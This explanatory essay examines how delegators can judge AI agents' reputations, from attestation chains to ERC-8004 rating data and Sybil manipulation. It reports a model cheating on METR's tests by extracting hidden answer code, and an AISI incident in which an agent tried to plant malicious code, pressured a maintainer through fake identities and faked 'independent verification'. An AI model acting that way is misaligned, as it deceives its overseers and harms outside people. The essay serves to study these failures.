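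The receipt goes into a permanent log of K's work, and the smart contract releases the payment. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for publishing feedback on agents, is an existing attempt at a public log. A log made only of receipts would omit K's failures, because delegators issue receipts only for successes. K's 480 receipts would look the same whether it had attempted 500 jobs or 900. If the escrow deposits were also public, a stranger could count 500 deposits and 480 receipts, and ask what happened to the other 20 jobs.

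Under the proposal, a job counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a bond that matches K's stake. If an automatic procedure can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. A stranger can see whether anyone challenged the job and how the panel ruled, but the absence of a challenge is weak evidence of quality. Suppose the stake and the bond are $200 each, a successful challenger recovers its bond and receives a $60 fee, and an unsuccessful one forfeits the bond. A challenge then pays on average only if the client is more than about 77% sure of winning. A client who is 70% sure that K made a serious mistake will stay silent, and the log will still show a success. If the winner also received K's stake, the threshold would fall to about 43%, but clients would have more reason to challenge good work.

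Some errors surface only after the dispute period. The parties to the contract may fall out eight months later and discover that the liability cap is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues would then have K's reputation lowered retroactively, even if K no longer owes anything. Since nobody can edit a permanent log, the correction has to be a new entry that refers to the old one, and anyone who computes a score has to read both. K's overall rate would fall to 95.8% and its rate on contracts to 70%. But by then the firm has little to gain from reporting the error, so many late discoveries probably never reach the log.

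### Three designs for the record

Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to implement a reputation. Each would preserve different facts about K's contract.

| Design | What it would hold about K's contract work | What a reader could not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof ledger of outcomes | Success or failure, time and computing used, whether K met the deadline and the constraints, and the firm's rating of the quality | Whether the firm judged the work competently |
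| Portfolio of signed credentials | A certificate for legal translation, signed by its issuer | How often K fails, and which tests it did not pass |
| Scores for how the work was done | One score for clear and sound explanations, another for following safety rules | Whether the translation is correct |

A blockchain ledger makes old entries hard to alter because each new block of entries contains a fingerprint computed from the block before it. Changing an old entry would change all the later fingerprints, and anyone with a copy could notice. K could not delete its five failed contracts, and a marketplace could not quietly remove a bad rating for a favored seller. But the ledger protects an entry only after someone has written it, so the thirty mistaken approvals from the earlier example would stay recorded as successes. Readers may even find them more convincing if they take "tamper-proof"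 to mean that someone has verified the contents. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs.

Credentials reflect differences between skills better. The firm could search for agents that a respected industry body has certified in legal translation, and K's 465 successes on other work would no longer hide its weakness on contracts. But an agent can choose which credentials to show. If K shows none for legal translation, a stranger can't tell whether K failed the test or never took it. A credential's reliability also depends on how carefully the issuer checked, so the reader has to judge the issuer as well as the agent.

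Scores for how the work was done could capture a breach of confidentiality that left no trace in the finished translation. Their weakness is that an agent's explanation may not describe what it did. Tomašev and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match its internal state. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, credits OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, since such training could lead a model to hide its intentions. A public score for clear reasoning would give operators a commercial motive to train models on their written reasoning.

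The designs can be used together, and Tomašev and colleagues offer the process scores as a complement to the others. A useful entry for K's contract would include the lawyer's verdict, the type of document, and a log of where K sent the text.

### Attestation and blame in a chain

So far K has done all the work itself. Now suppose the firm (A) gives the contract to K (B), and K asks another agent (C) to settle the legal terms. A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C. B may not want A to know who its supplier is.

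In the proposal, B monitors C and sends A a signed report. The paper's sample report gives a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A can confirm that B signed the report but can't directly check the 0.87, so it has to judge how well B checks C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. The quality of that monitoring makes a large difference. Suppose C gets 10% of its jobs wrong. If B catches 80% of the errors and rejects no good work, about 2.2% of the work it passes on is faulty, compared with 10% if it catches none.

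When B delivers the finished contract, it also hands over the attestations from further down the chain. A first checks B's own work and then checks that B verified C's. In the paper, A does this second check by examining an attestation signed by C, but C's signature shows only what C claims to have delivered. A also needs a statement signed by B that B checked C's work.

Each extra link adds a chance that a check was unsound. If each link is sound 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of two is sound about 90% of the time and a chain of three about 86%. The firm requires 90% for an unchecked contract, so it could barely accept two links and could not accept three.

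Existing software does little to support such chains. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that agents use to find one another and exchange tasks, has no standard place to attach a chain of signatures or a proof. An agent using A2A can accept a task marked as complete without further verification. Tomašev and colleagues propose a new field in which the delegator states what evidence it requires, who will validate it and whether it needs a signature. An agent that could not supply the evidence would have to decline the task before starting.

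Suppose C translates "gross negligence" as "negligence", K doesn't notice, and the firm suffers a loss. The firm can hold K liable under their agreement, even though C made the error, and K can seek compensation from C under theirs. The failure belongs on K's public record because K chose C and approved its work. C's record should also include the wrong term, to warn C's other clients, with a link to K's entry so that readers don't mistake one bad contract for two. If K had sent C a faulty glossary, however, the failure should be K's alone. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent account of who delegated what to whom, and it would have to include the original instructions to show who was at fault in such a case.

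The delegator can also be to blame. In the earlier forged-invoice example, K's rival did exactly what its client asked, so a simple ledger would list the job as a success. Tomašev and colleagues want audits to distinguish an agent's failure to carry out a task from a malicious instruction. Whether the rival deserves a bad entry depends on what it could see. If the client asked for an invoice on another company's letterhead with a new bank account, the agent had reason to ask questions. A more careful forger might order the letterhead from one agent and the payment details from another. Tomašev and colleagues warn that malicious intent may become visible only when someone combines the results. In that case, neither agent may have had grounds to refuse.

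To assign blame fairly, an auditor needs the client's signed instructions, or a fingerprint of them to compare with the original. The client should get a bad entry too, which the proposal allows because human participants also have reputations. Refusals need their own category, because K would otherwise be penalized for behaving well. If it refused ten forgeries and the log counted them as unfinished jobs, its score would fall from 96% to 94%.

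### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a score can depend on how the scorer classifies each attempt. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

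METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The same attempts produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than twenty. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead judged the model's abilities from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI.

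The choice would matter for K as well. Suppose K pasted confidential text into an outside website during three of its 15 successful contract jobs. Its success rate on contracts is 60% if those three jobs count as failures, 71% if they are discarded, and 75% if they count as successes. The firm should count them as failures because K broke a stated limit. A client who wants a published law translated has nothing to keep confidential, so they might reasonably count them as successes. If the record labels the three jobs separately, each client can apply its own rule.

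METR also discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A stranger likewise needs to know who could influence any attestation. A lawyer who needs permission from K's operator to publish a bad result provides weaker evidence than one who is free to publish it.

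### What completion counts miss

METR knew about the cheating it had to classify, but a record of completed tasks can omit misconduct altogether. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, aimed at real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

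If a ledger recorded only whether an agent solved its challenge, a run with such an attack could have the same entry as one in which the agent stayed within the test. AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then reviewed all the runs using automated scans of the transcripts and expert analysis, which would not have been possible with a log of outcomes alone. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behavior that it may have missed.

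Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration not available to the public.

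AISI shares some of the blame. In several runs, an error in its instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents not to manipulate people. Yet in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed. A fair entry would include both AISI's error and the agent's conduct.

The incident also shows the limits of attestation. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an extract from AISI's technical paper in which the agent uses one account to claim it reviewed the disputed code and found no malware, then uses its other account to thank the first for "independent verification". The agent could have signed both statements with valid keys, and a stranger would have seen two attestations that agreed.

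### What developers publish about their agents

There is much less public evidence on agents already in use than any of these designs would require. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them. The researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 and documented such tests for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The other four fall into neither group. HubSpot's Breeze Agents may be one of them, since an outside firm tested the product's security but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

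Developers of nine agents report results on capability benchmarks. Only four agents have their own system card, a document describing a system's tests and risks. Few safety evaluations cover the whole agent instead of the underlying model, although tools and memory can change what the model does. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page identifies 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them, the same four that have system cards.

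Tools for creating better records are also uncommon. Ten of the 30 agents give users a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit. Six support A2A. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where a request came from but not whether the agent did its task well.

Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. A missing result therefore doesn't mean that nobody ran a test. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

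Even if one company discloses more, it may still be unclear who caused a failure. With Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot the platform, and a business customer configures and deploys the agent. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model's underlying behavior. A record in the agent's name alone would not show which of the three to avoid. The Index also excludes agents built for a single field, so a firm would not find evidence there on a specialist translator such as K.

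## Testing whether a public record can be believed

When developers publish so little about their agents, a delegator can look for a record that clients write themselves. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for publishing feedback on agents, has provided one since it launched on Ethereum's main network on January 29, 2026. Every entry is public, so anyone can examine the record before relying on it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the records on three blockchains and concluded that the ratings cannot yet support a decision about whom to trust.

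In the first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out to let agents from different organizations find and hire one another without earlier dealings. They wanted stronger evidence where more is at risk, and their examples range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis.

### What the registries hold

An account on a blockchain is called an address. Whoever holds its secret key can write to the ledger from it, and anyone can create as many addresses as they like. Each write costs a small fee, called gas. ERC-8004 defines three smart contracts, or registries, for each blockchain that adopts it.

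The *identity registry* gives an agent a number and a token, which is a unique item on the ledger that someone owns. The token points to a file, usually kept elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists the web addresses where clients can reach it. If the owner sells the token, the ratings go with it.

The *reputation registry* stores feedback. If the firm rated K's work, the entry would contain K's number, the firm's address, a value such as 95, the number of decimal places in that value, and up to two tags such as "quality" and "legal-translation". The firm could link to a file with task details and proof that it paid. It could later revoke the rating, which would mark the entry as revoked but not delete it. Anyone could attach a response to the entry, for example to show that K gave a refund.

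According to QuickNode (2026), anyone with an Ethereum wallet can rate an agent, except the agent's owner or an operator the owner approved. Early drafts were stricter, and one that Ethereum published used scores from 0 to 100 and required an agent to authorize a client before the client could rate it. Requiring authorization would have stopped strangers from attacking K with bad ratings, but it would also have let K choose its own reviewers.

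The *validation registry* is for independent checks. K would submit a job and name a validator, who would publish a verdict. The validator might rerun the job with money at stake, supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or use secure hardware that attests to which program ran.

Such checks could supply what client ratings lack, but the validation registry still seems to be missing from the main networks. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment by May 13, 2026. In July, 0G Labs (2026), which runs another blockchain, announced that the official ERC-8004 code now covered its network, but named only the identity and reputation registries. The standard also seems unfinished. Around May, a participant in a forum discussion of *ERC-8126*, a companion standard, said that ERC-8004 was still a draft and that its validation registry was being refined. In October, *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and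 Kate, 2026) still called ERC-8004 "a proposed standard".

The companion standard, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), is now final. It defines checks on things such as an agent's code, web application and wallet. These checks could reveal a security hole but not a mistranslated clause.

### What the data show

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. They also looked for signs of a *Sybil attack*, in which one party uses many false identities to sway a rating or a vote.

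| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
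| Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once suspected entries are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are at work. On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents have no link to a file, and 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is harmless, since platforms register identities in bulk for their users. One platform account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses.

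Xiong and colleagues argue that an average rating is a useful signal of trust only under four conditions. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile ratings must not be enough to move the average to any value. Each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator can gain. They found that the reputation registry met none of these conditions.

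### Ratings on different scales

The registry accepts almost any number and any tag. The examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* include an uptime of 99.77%, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $560. If K had a quality rating of 95 and a response time of 560, its unfiltered average would be 327.5, and it could raise that average by responding more slowly. This kind of mixture occurs on Base, where 764 values exceed 100 and 730 of them are revenues.

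A reader can ask for the average under a single tag, but people use the same tag in different ways. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Their mean of 36.5 doesn't describe the opinion of either group. On Base, all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" are zero, so a reader can't use them to tell a good agent from a bad one.

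### How few ratings move a score

Because the registry sets almost no limit on values, a single rating can move an average to almost any value. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, an attacker can change the mean to τ by submitting one rating of (n + 1)τ − nm. Suppose K's 500 jobs are recorded as 480 ratings of 100 and 20 of 0, for a mean of 96. One rating of −22,950 would lower the mean to 50. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero.

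Restricting ratings to a range, such as 0 to 100, prevents this but leaves a slower attack. After k extra ratings at the maximum, v_max, the mean is (nm + k·v_max) / (n + k). Setting this equal to the target and solving for k gives

k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up

An agent whose ten ratings average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90 (10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10). At the median cost on Base, those ten ratings cost about three cents in total.

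K's operator could use the same method on contracts. K has 20 contract ratings with a mean of 75, so the operator would need 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 false ratings, which would cost about eight cents in total. The firm would then see the 90% it requires for unchecked work, although K would still fail one contract in four.

Most real agents are easier to promote than K because they have few ratings, averaging between two and seven depending on the blockchain. Among ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

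An attacker can also use false bad ratings. Lowering a mean of n ratings from m to τ takes n(m − τ) / (τ − v_min) ratings at the minimum, v_min, rounded up. Near the top of the scale, lowering the mean takes fewer ratings than raising it, because the minimum is much further from the mean than the maximum is. For an agent with ten ratings that average 90, two ratings of 0 bring the average below 80, while raising an average of ten ratings from 80 to 90 takes ten ratings of 100.

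A competitor could push K's overall score below 90 by submitting 34 ratings of 0, which would cost about nine cents on Base. This would stop K's work for any delegator that automatically revokes permissions when the score falls below 90.

### Ratings without evidence of a job

Xiong and colleagues counted a record as having evidence if its linked file declared a payment or identified a task. Between 98.7% and 100% of records had neither, depending on the blockchain. The registry doesn't verify these declarations, so the share of ratings backed by proven interactions could be even lower.

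They also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone through x402, a web payment protocol that many agents accept. x402 payments are often made in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had sent a USDC transfer of the kind x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

Some of the other ratings may still be honest. A client might have paid by card or from another address, or used a free service. An automated monitor might have tested whether an agent was online without hiring it. But a reader can't tell these honest ratings from false ones, so the firm shouldn't count an unsupported rating as a completed job.

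### Cost and gain

Submitting a rating costs only gas. Xiong and colleagues compared that cost, $0.0027 per rating, with the payments that agents on Base had received through x402. The median was $0.70 per agent, 259 times the cost of one rating, and the mean was $16.74.

An agent's past income is only a rough guide to what a manipulator could gain, since the agent may have earned it without false ratings. The gain depends on how much extra work a better score would bring. For K's operator, one more contract at almost any price would repay the eight cents. Manipulation could therefore probably earn more than it costs, as the comparison suggests, though the factor of 259 means little. The sums also suggest that few clients yet trusted these agents with anything expensive, and Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulation had cost anyone money.

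### Inferring who is behind the ratings

The one built-in defense, a ban on owners rating their own agents, applies only to known addresses. An owner can get around it by sending a little money to a new address and rating from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such cases by tracing which address had first sent money to each reviewer, and they treated groups of reviewers with the same source as suspected Sybils.

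Without the suspected entries, about 28,400 of the 34,500 rated agents would have no feedback. Among the agents that would still have other ratings, the suspected entries had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. The drop on BNB Smart Chain could have happened without anyone attacking competitors, because most ratings there are between 70 and 80 and look automated. A program that gives every agent about 75 will lower the score of any agent that others rate highly.

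A shared source of money is imperfect evidence of a shared owner. An exchange can send funds to thousands of unrelated customers from one address, and a platform may give its users some starting money. Xiong and colleagues left out groups whose first funder was a smart contract, but exchanges and platforms can also pay from ordinary addresses. A company might also openly run a hundred addresses that test whether agents are online, and the method would count these as one opinion even though the company isn't committing fraud. The method also misses an attacker who funds each false identity from a different source.

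The reviewers' behavior strengthens the suspicion. In the largest groups, addresses rated many agents one after another, giving the same scores and tags. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues consider this more consistent with automated rating than with independent reviews. That seems right for the largest groups, but the exact percentages in the table are less certain.

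A second analysis, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, is slightly more favorable to the record. OB-David examined Ethereum data to June 9, 2026, and found a positive association between blockchain activity and adjusted reputation, so some of the ratings may carry real information. However, an operator who buys false ratings can also fake activity, which would produce the same association.

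### The designers' answer

The designers never recommended the plain average, and their draft on Ethereum's site warns that summarizing all ratings without filtering by reviewer invites Sybil attacks and spam. In the deployed version, anyone who requests a summary must supply a list of reviewers. The designers expected others to build reputation systems for reviewers and left complicated scoring to those systems. They describe their own contribution as making the signals public and putting them in a common format.

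The registry achieves that aim, and Xiong and colleagues agree that it succeeds in publishing identities and feedback. They object that the systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet, and that any such system would start from the same unsupported ratings. The required list also doesn't guarantee that callers choose reviewers carefully, because a caller can list every address that has ever rated the agent.

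The filter would be useful to a firm that already knew whom to believe. Suppose the firm has confirmed the addresses of five law firms and asks only for their ratings of K. Thirty false ratings from strangers would then have no effect. But if none of the five has used K, the firm learns nothing from the registry. The filter is therefore least useful to a new delegator who has no such contacts and most needs help.

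### Which remedies would help

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard but have not tested them. Most would raise the cost of manipulation without preventing it.

Typed values would give each tag a fixed unit, range and direction, and the registry would reject any value that didn't fit. A response time could no longer raise a quality score, and nobody could submit −22,950. This would take little work and be useful, but K's operator could still buy thirty ratings of 100.

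A single extreme rating hardly affects a median, and an attacker needs roughly as many false ratings as honest ones to control it. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that raises the cost of an attack on Base from a fraction of a cent to about four dollars. But medians are unsuitable for records of success and failure. K succeeded in 15 of 20 contracts, so the median of its contract results is 100, the same as for an agent that never failed. For such records, a mean of values limited to 0 and 100 is more informative, as long as something else limits false entries.

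**Proof of payment.** If every rating had to refer to a settled payment, a competitor who wanted to give K 34 bad ratings would have to buy 34 jobs from K. At $100 a job, the competitor would pay K $3,400. Proof of payment is much weaker against false praise because K's operator can pay K from another address and get the money back. If a marketplace took a 5% fee, thirty such jobs would cost the operator $150, which is far more than eight cents but could still be worthwhile for someone who wants a steady supply of contracts.

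Payment-linked ratings can also leave out failed jobs, as a log of signed receipts does. In the forum discussion *ERC-8004*, for example, a developer of Assay Protocol reports that its software submits feedback after every successful escrow settlement.

Reviewers could put up a stake, which they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, a contributor proposes that agents should also stake more as they take on more valuable tasks. Either way, someone has to decide who is right, which is hard when the work is a translation. A stake also discourages honest reviewers, who gain little from writing a review and would risk losing money.

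**Limits per funder.** A reputation system could count all reviewers with the same source of money as one. If K's thirty false reviewers shared a funder, their praise would raise K's contract average only from 75 to about 76. But an attacker could fund each address separately, and honest customers of the same exchange might be counted as one reviewer. Applying the limit to each verified person or company would be fairer, but it requires reviewers to identify themselves. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, points out that outsiders can already link all of a client's ratings and infer patterns in its business. A firm that sends out confidential contracts may not want competitors to know when it does so or which agent it uses.

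These measures would work best together. Typed values prevent the easiest attacks, proof of payment protects good agents from false complaints, and limits per funder make false praise harder to produce in bulk. A firm can apply some of this itself without waiting for a new standard, by downloading the ratings, discarding those without evidence, and counting each group of related reviewers once.

### One score for everyone, or limits between particular parties

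Another approach gives more weight to reviewers who are themselves trusted. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, calculates a single global score for each participant in this way. Each participant divides its trust among the others, and the calculation starts with a few participants that the system's designers trust in advance. It then repeats the following step until the scores settle:

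new score of j = (1 − a) × sum over all i of (score of i × share of i's trust given to j) + a × (starting share of j)

The constant a determines how much weight the starting participants keep. False identities that praise only one another gain nothing unless trust reaches them from outside, but even a little outside trust can give them a large share of the total. Suppose a is 0.1, and the only starting participant, P, gives 90% of its trust to an honest agent and 10% to a false one. The honest agent gives all its trust back to P, while the false agent and an accomplice give all theirs to each other. The scores settle at about 0.37 for P, 0.30 for the honest agent and 0.33 for the false agent and its accomplice together, so the pair holds a third of the total after receiving only a tenth of P's trust. Adding a thousand more accomplices would not increase that share.

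Even a score that resists false identities doesn't limit how much money people risk because of it. If a thousand clients each send the accomplices $100 after reading their score, they risk $100,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit this sum directly. Instead of relying on a score, each participant sets a monetary limit on its trust in each of the others it knows. A client can pay a stranger only through a chain of participants connected by these limits.

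Suppose the firm extends $300 of trust to a law firm, which extends $200 to K. The firm can then send K at most $200 along that chain. A payment reserves part of this limit until the firm gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback frees the reserved amount, while negative feedback uses it up permanently. Praise from ten thousand false clients doesn't raise the limit, because it doesn't change how much the firm or the law firm is willing to risk. More generally, honest participants cannot have more money at risk in payments to dishonest ones than the total trust they have extended to them.

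False complaints are also a danger, since an attacker could hire honest agents and use up their limits with negative feedback. Under AgentValve, the attacker must first pay honest agents and approve their work to get a path into the honest part of the network. If chains can have at most four links, each dollar it pays honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust between them.

Zhang and colleagues prove these bounds, and in their simulations the amount at risk stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 false identities. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The scheme needs some participants whom everyone can assume to be honest at the start, and a new agent has to pay one of them for its first link.

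AgentValve would solve only part of the problem for the firm's contracts. Its limits cover the payment, but most of the $900 loss from a bad translation comes later, when the parties rely on the wrong text. The limits also don't distinguish between kinds of work. The law firm might extend $200 of trust to K because its brochures are excellent, and the same $200 would also be available for contracts. AgentValve therefore protects better against an agent that takes the money and delivers nothing than against an honest agent that is bad at the job.

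### Questions to ask of a public record

A delegator can put the same questions to a marketplace's star ratings, a developer's list of satisfied clients or a blockchain registry:

- Who can add an entry, and what does it cost them?
- Do all the numbers behind the score use the same scale, and do they concern the kind of work I need?
- What shows that each job took place, and would a failed job appear as well?
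- How many independent people or companies wrote the entries?
- How many false entries would carry the score across my threshold, and who would gain from adding them?
- How many entries are left if I discard those I can't confirm?

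## Forming a belief from the record and updating it from experience

Suppose the firm checks K's record against those questions and all 500 entries pass. Each has proof of payment, and the clients have no connection with K or one another. The firm still doesn't know how likely K is to translate the firm's next contract properly. To estimate that, it has to decide which past jobs count as evidence and how much its own experience should change the estimate.

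### Which past jobs count

The firm's choice of reference class can matter more than any later calculation, as the gap between K's 96% overall and 75% on contracts shows. In *TRAVOS*, a model for software agents deciding which other agents to rely on, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) reason that an agent may behave differently from one service to another. They would have a delegator assess each kind of work separately, because an agent's record on similar obligations is the best guide to how it will meet a new one.

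K's poor results on contracts are unlikely to be bad luck. If K were as good at contracts as at its other work, where it succeeded in 465 of 480 jobs, the chance of five or more failures in 20 contracts would be about 3 in 10,000.

A record full of easy jobs can mislead even if every entry is true. Compare K with an agent that specializes in contracts:

| | Contracts | Other work | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
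| K | 15 of 20 (75%) | 465 of 480 (97%) | 480 of 500 (96.0%) |
| Specialist | 360 of 400 (90%) | 98 of 100 (98%) | 458 of 500 (91.6%) |

The specialist is better at both kinds of work, but K has the higher public score because nearly all of its jobs were easy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A client that sorts agents by public score will send its contracts to K.

A reference class can also be too narrow. Suppose the firm's next job is a German supply contract, and K's record contains four of those, all successes. An agent that gets 75% of such contracts right would get all four right about 32% of the time, so those four jobs alone are weak evidence of K's success rate. The firm should use all 20 contracts unless it has a specific reason to think that German supply contracts are easier. It should also choose the class before looking at the results, because someone who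 already wants to hire K can usually find a class in which K did well.

An average can hide differences in reliability even within a suitable class. One agent with a 75% success rate might mistranslate every contract that contains a liability cap and get the rest right. Another might fail at random on a quarter of contracts. The firm can use the first agent safely by withholding contracts with liability caps, but has no such rule for the second. Giving each agent the same contract several times would help tell them apart, since the first would repeat its mistake and the second usually wouldn't.

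### Turning the record into a probability

The simplest method is to keep a tally of successes and failures. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, based a rating scheme for online commerce on such a tally. The scheme uses the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the results so far. Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape. The height of the curve at a success rate p is proportional to

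p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The delegator starts with a = 1 and b = 1, which makes the curve flat, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. It then adds 1 to a for each success and 1 to b for each failure. The mean of the curve, a / (a + b), is the probability that the next job will succeed. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven successes and one failure produce Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.80. The raw success rate is 0.875, but with only eight jobs, the starting values pull the estimate toward one half. With hundreds of jobs, they hardly affect it.

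The firm has seen none of K's 20 public contract jobs itself, so it counts each one as half a job. That adds 7.5 successes and 2.5 failures to the starting values and gives Beta(8.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.708. This is too low for unchecked work, which needs 0.90, but just high enough for contracts with the $10 check, on which the firm can expect to earn about $8 each. The firm starts sending K contracts, and for now its lawyer also reads each translation closely enough to find any failure.

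| | Tally | Firm's belief about contracts | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contract record, at half weight | 8.5 and 3.5 | 0.708 | 480 of 500 (96.0%) |
| After 24 monitored successes | 32.5 and 3.5 | 0.903 | 504 of 524 (96.2%) |
| After one failure | 32.5 and 4.5 | 0.878 | 504 of 525 (96.0%) |

The firm's belief rises by almost twenty points, falls back below the threshold for unchecked work after a single failure, and rises above it again only after nine more successes. K's public score ends where it began, so a client that looked only at the score could not tell that anything had happened.

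The $10 check is worth its price until the firm's belief passes 0.986. The belief starts at 0.708, so K would need more than 240 successes in a row to raise it that far, and each failure would add another 71 to the number required. At two contracts a week, that would take more than two years. The firm should therefore keep checking K's contracts long after the 24 successes that take K past the threshold for unchecked work.

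These figures assume that the lawyer finds every failure. A delegator learns less from a job that passes a weaker check. If the firm had relied on the $10 check alone, which misses one failure in five, some of the 24 apparent successes might have been unnoticed failures. Allowing for this lowers the belief from 0.903 to about 0.886, which is too low to justify leaving the work unchecked.

The firm should also ask why K did so well. An agent that succeeds on 75% of contracts would complete 24 in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Under the firm's starting belief, which allowed for K being better than that, the chance of such a run was still only about 1.3%. K may have been unlucky in its earlier contracts. The firm's contracts may also be easier than those in the public record, in which case its new belief applies only to contracts like its own. Or K's operator may have changed the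 model, so the old entries would describe a different agent.

A tally needs only two numbers for each agent and kind of work. An AI delegator with no memory of past dealings could keep them in a file and do the arithmetic with a few lines of code. That would probably be safer than relying on an overconfident model's stated confidence.

### How much weight to give other people's reports

The firm's half weight was a judgment, and a different one would have changed its decisions:

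| Weight on the 20 public contract jobs | Belief before any monitored job | Successes in a row to pass 0.90 | Successes in a row to pass 0.986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 9 | 71 |
| One quarter | 0.679 | 16 | 156 |
| One half | 0.708 | 24 | 241 |
| Full | 0.727 | 39 | 411 |

Giving K's public record less weight makes the firm more cautious at first, but then lets K earn its trust faster. If the firm gives the record no weight, K doesn't qualify for contracts even with the check. If the firm tries K anyway, K needs only 9 successes in a row to pass 0.90, compared with 39 at full weight, because the firm is also ignoring the five failures that strangers reported.

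Jøsang and Ismail calculate the weight from the reputation of whoever is reporting. Suppose a client reports r successes and s failures by K, and the firm's own dealings with that client consist of g good ones and h bad ones. The client's report then adds this many successes to the firm's tally:

2gr / ((h + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2g)

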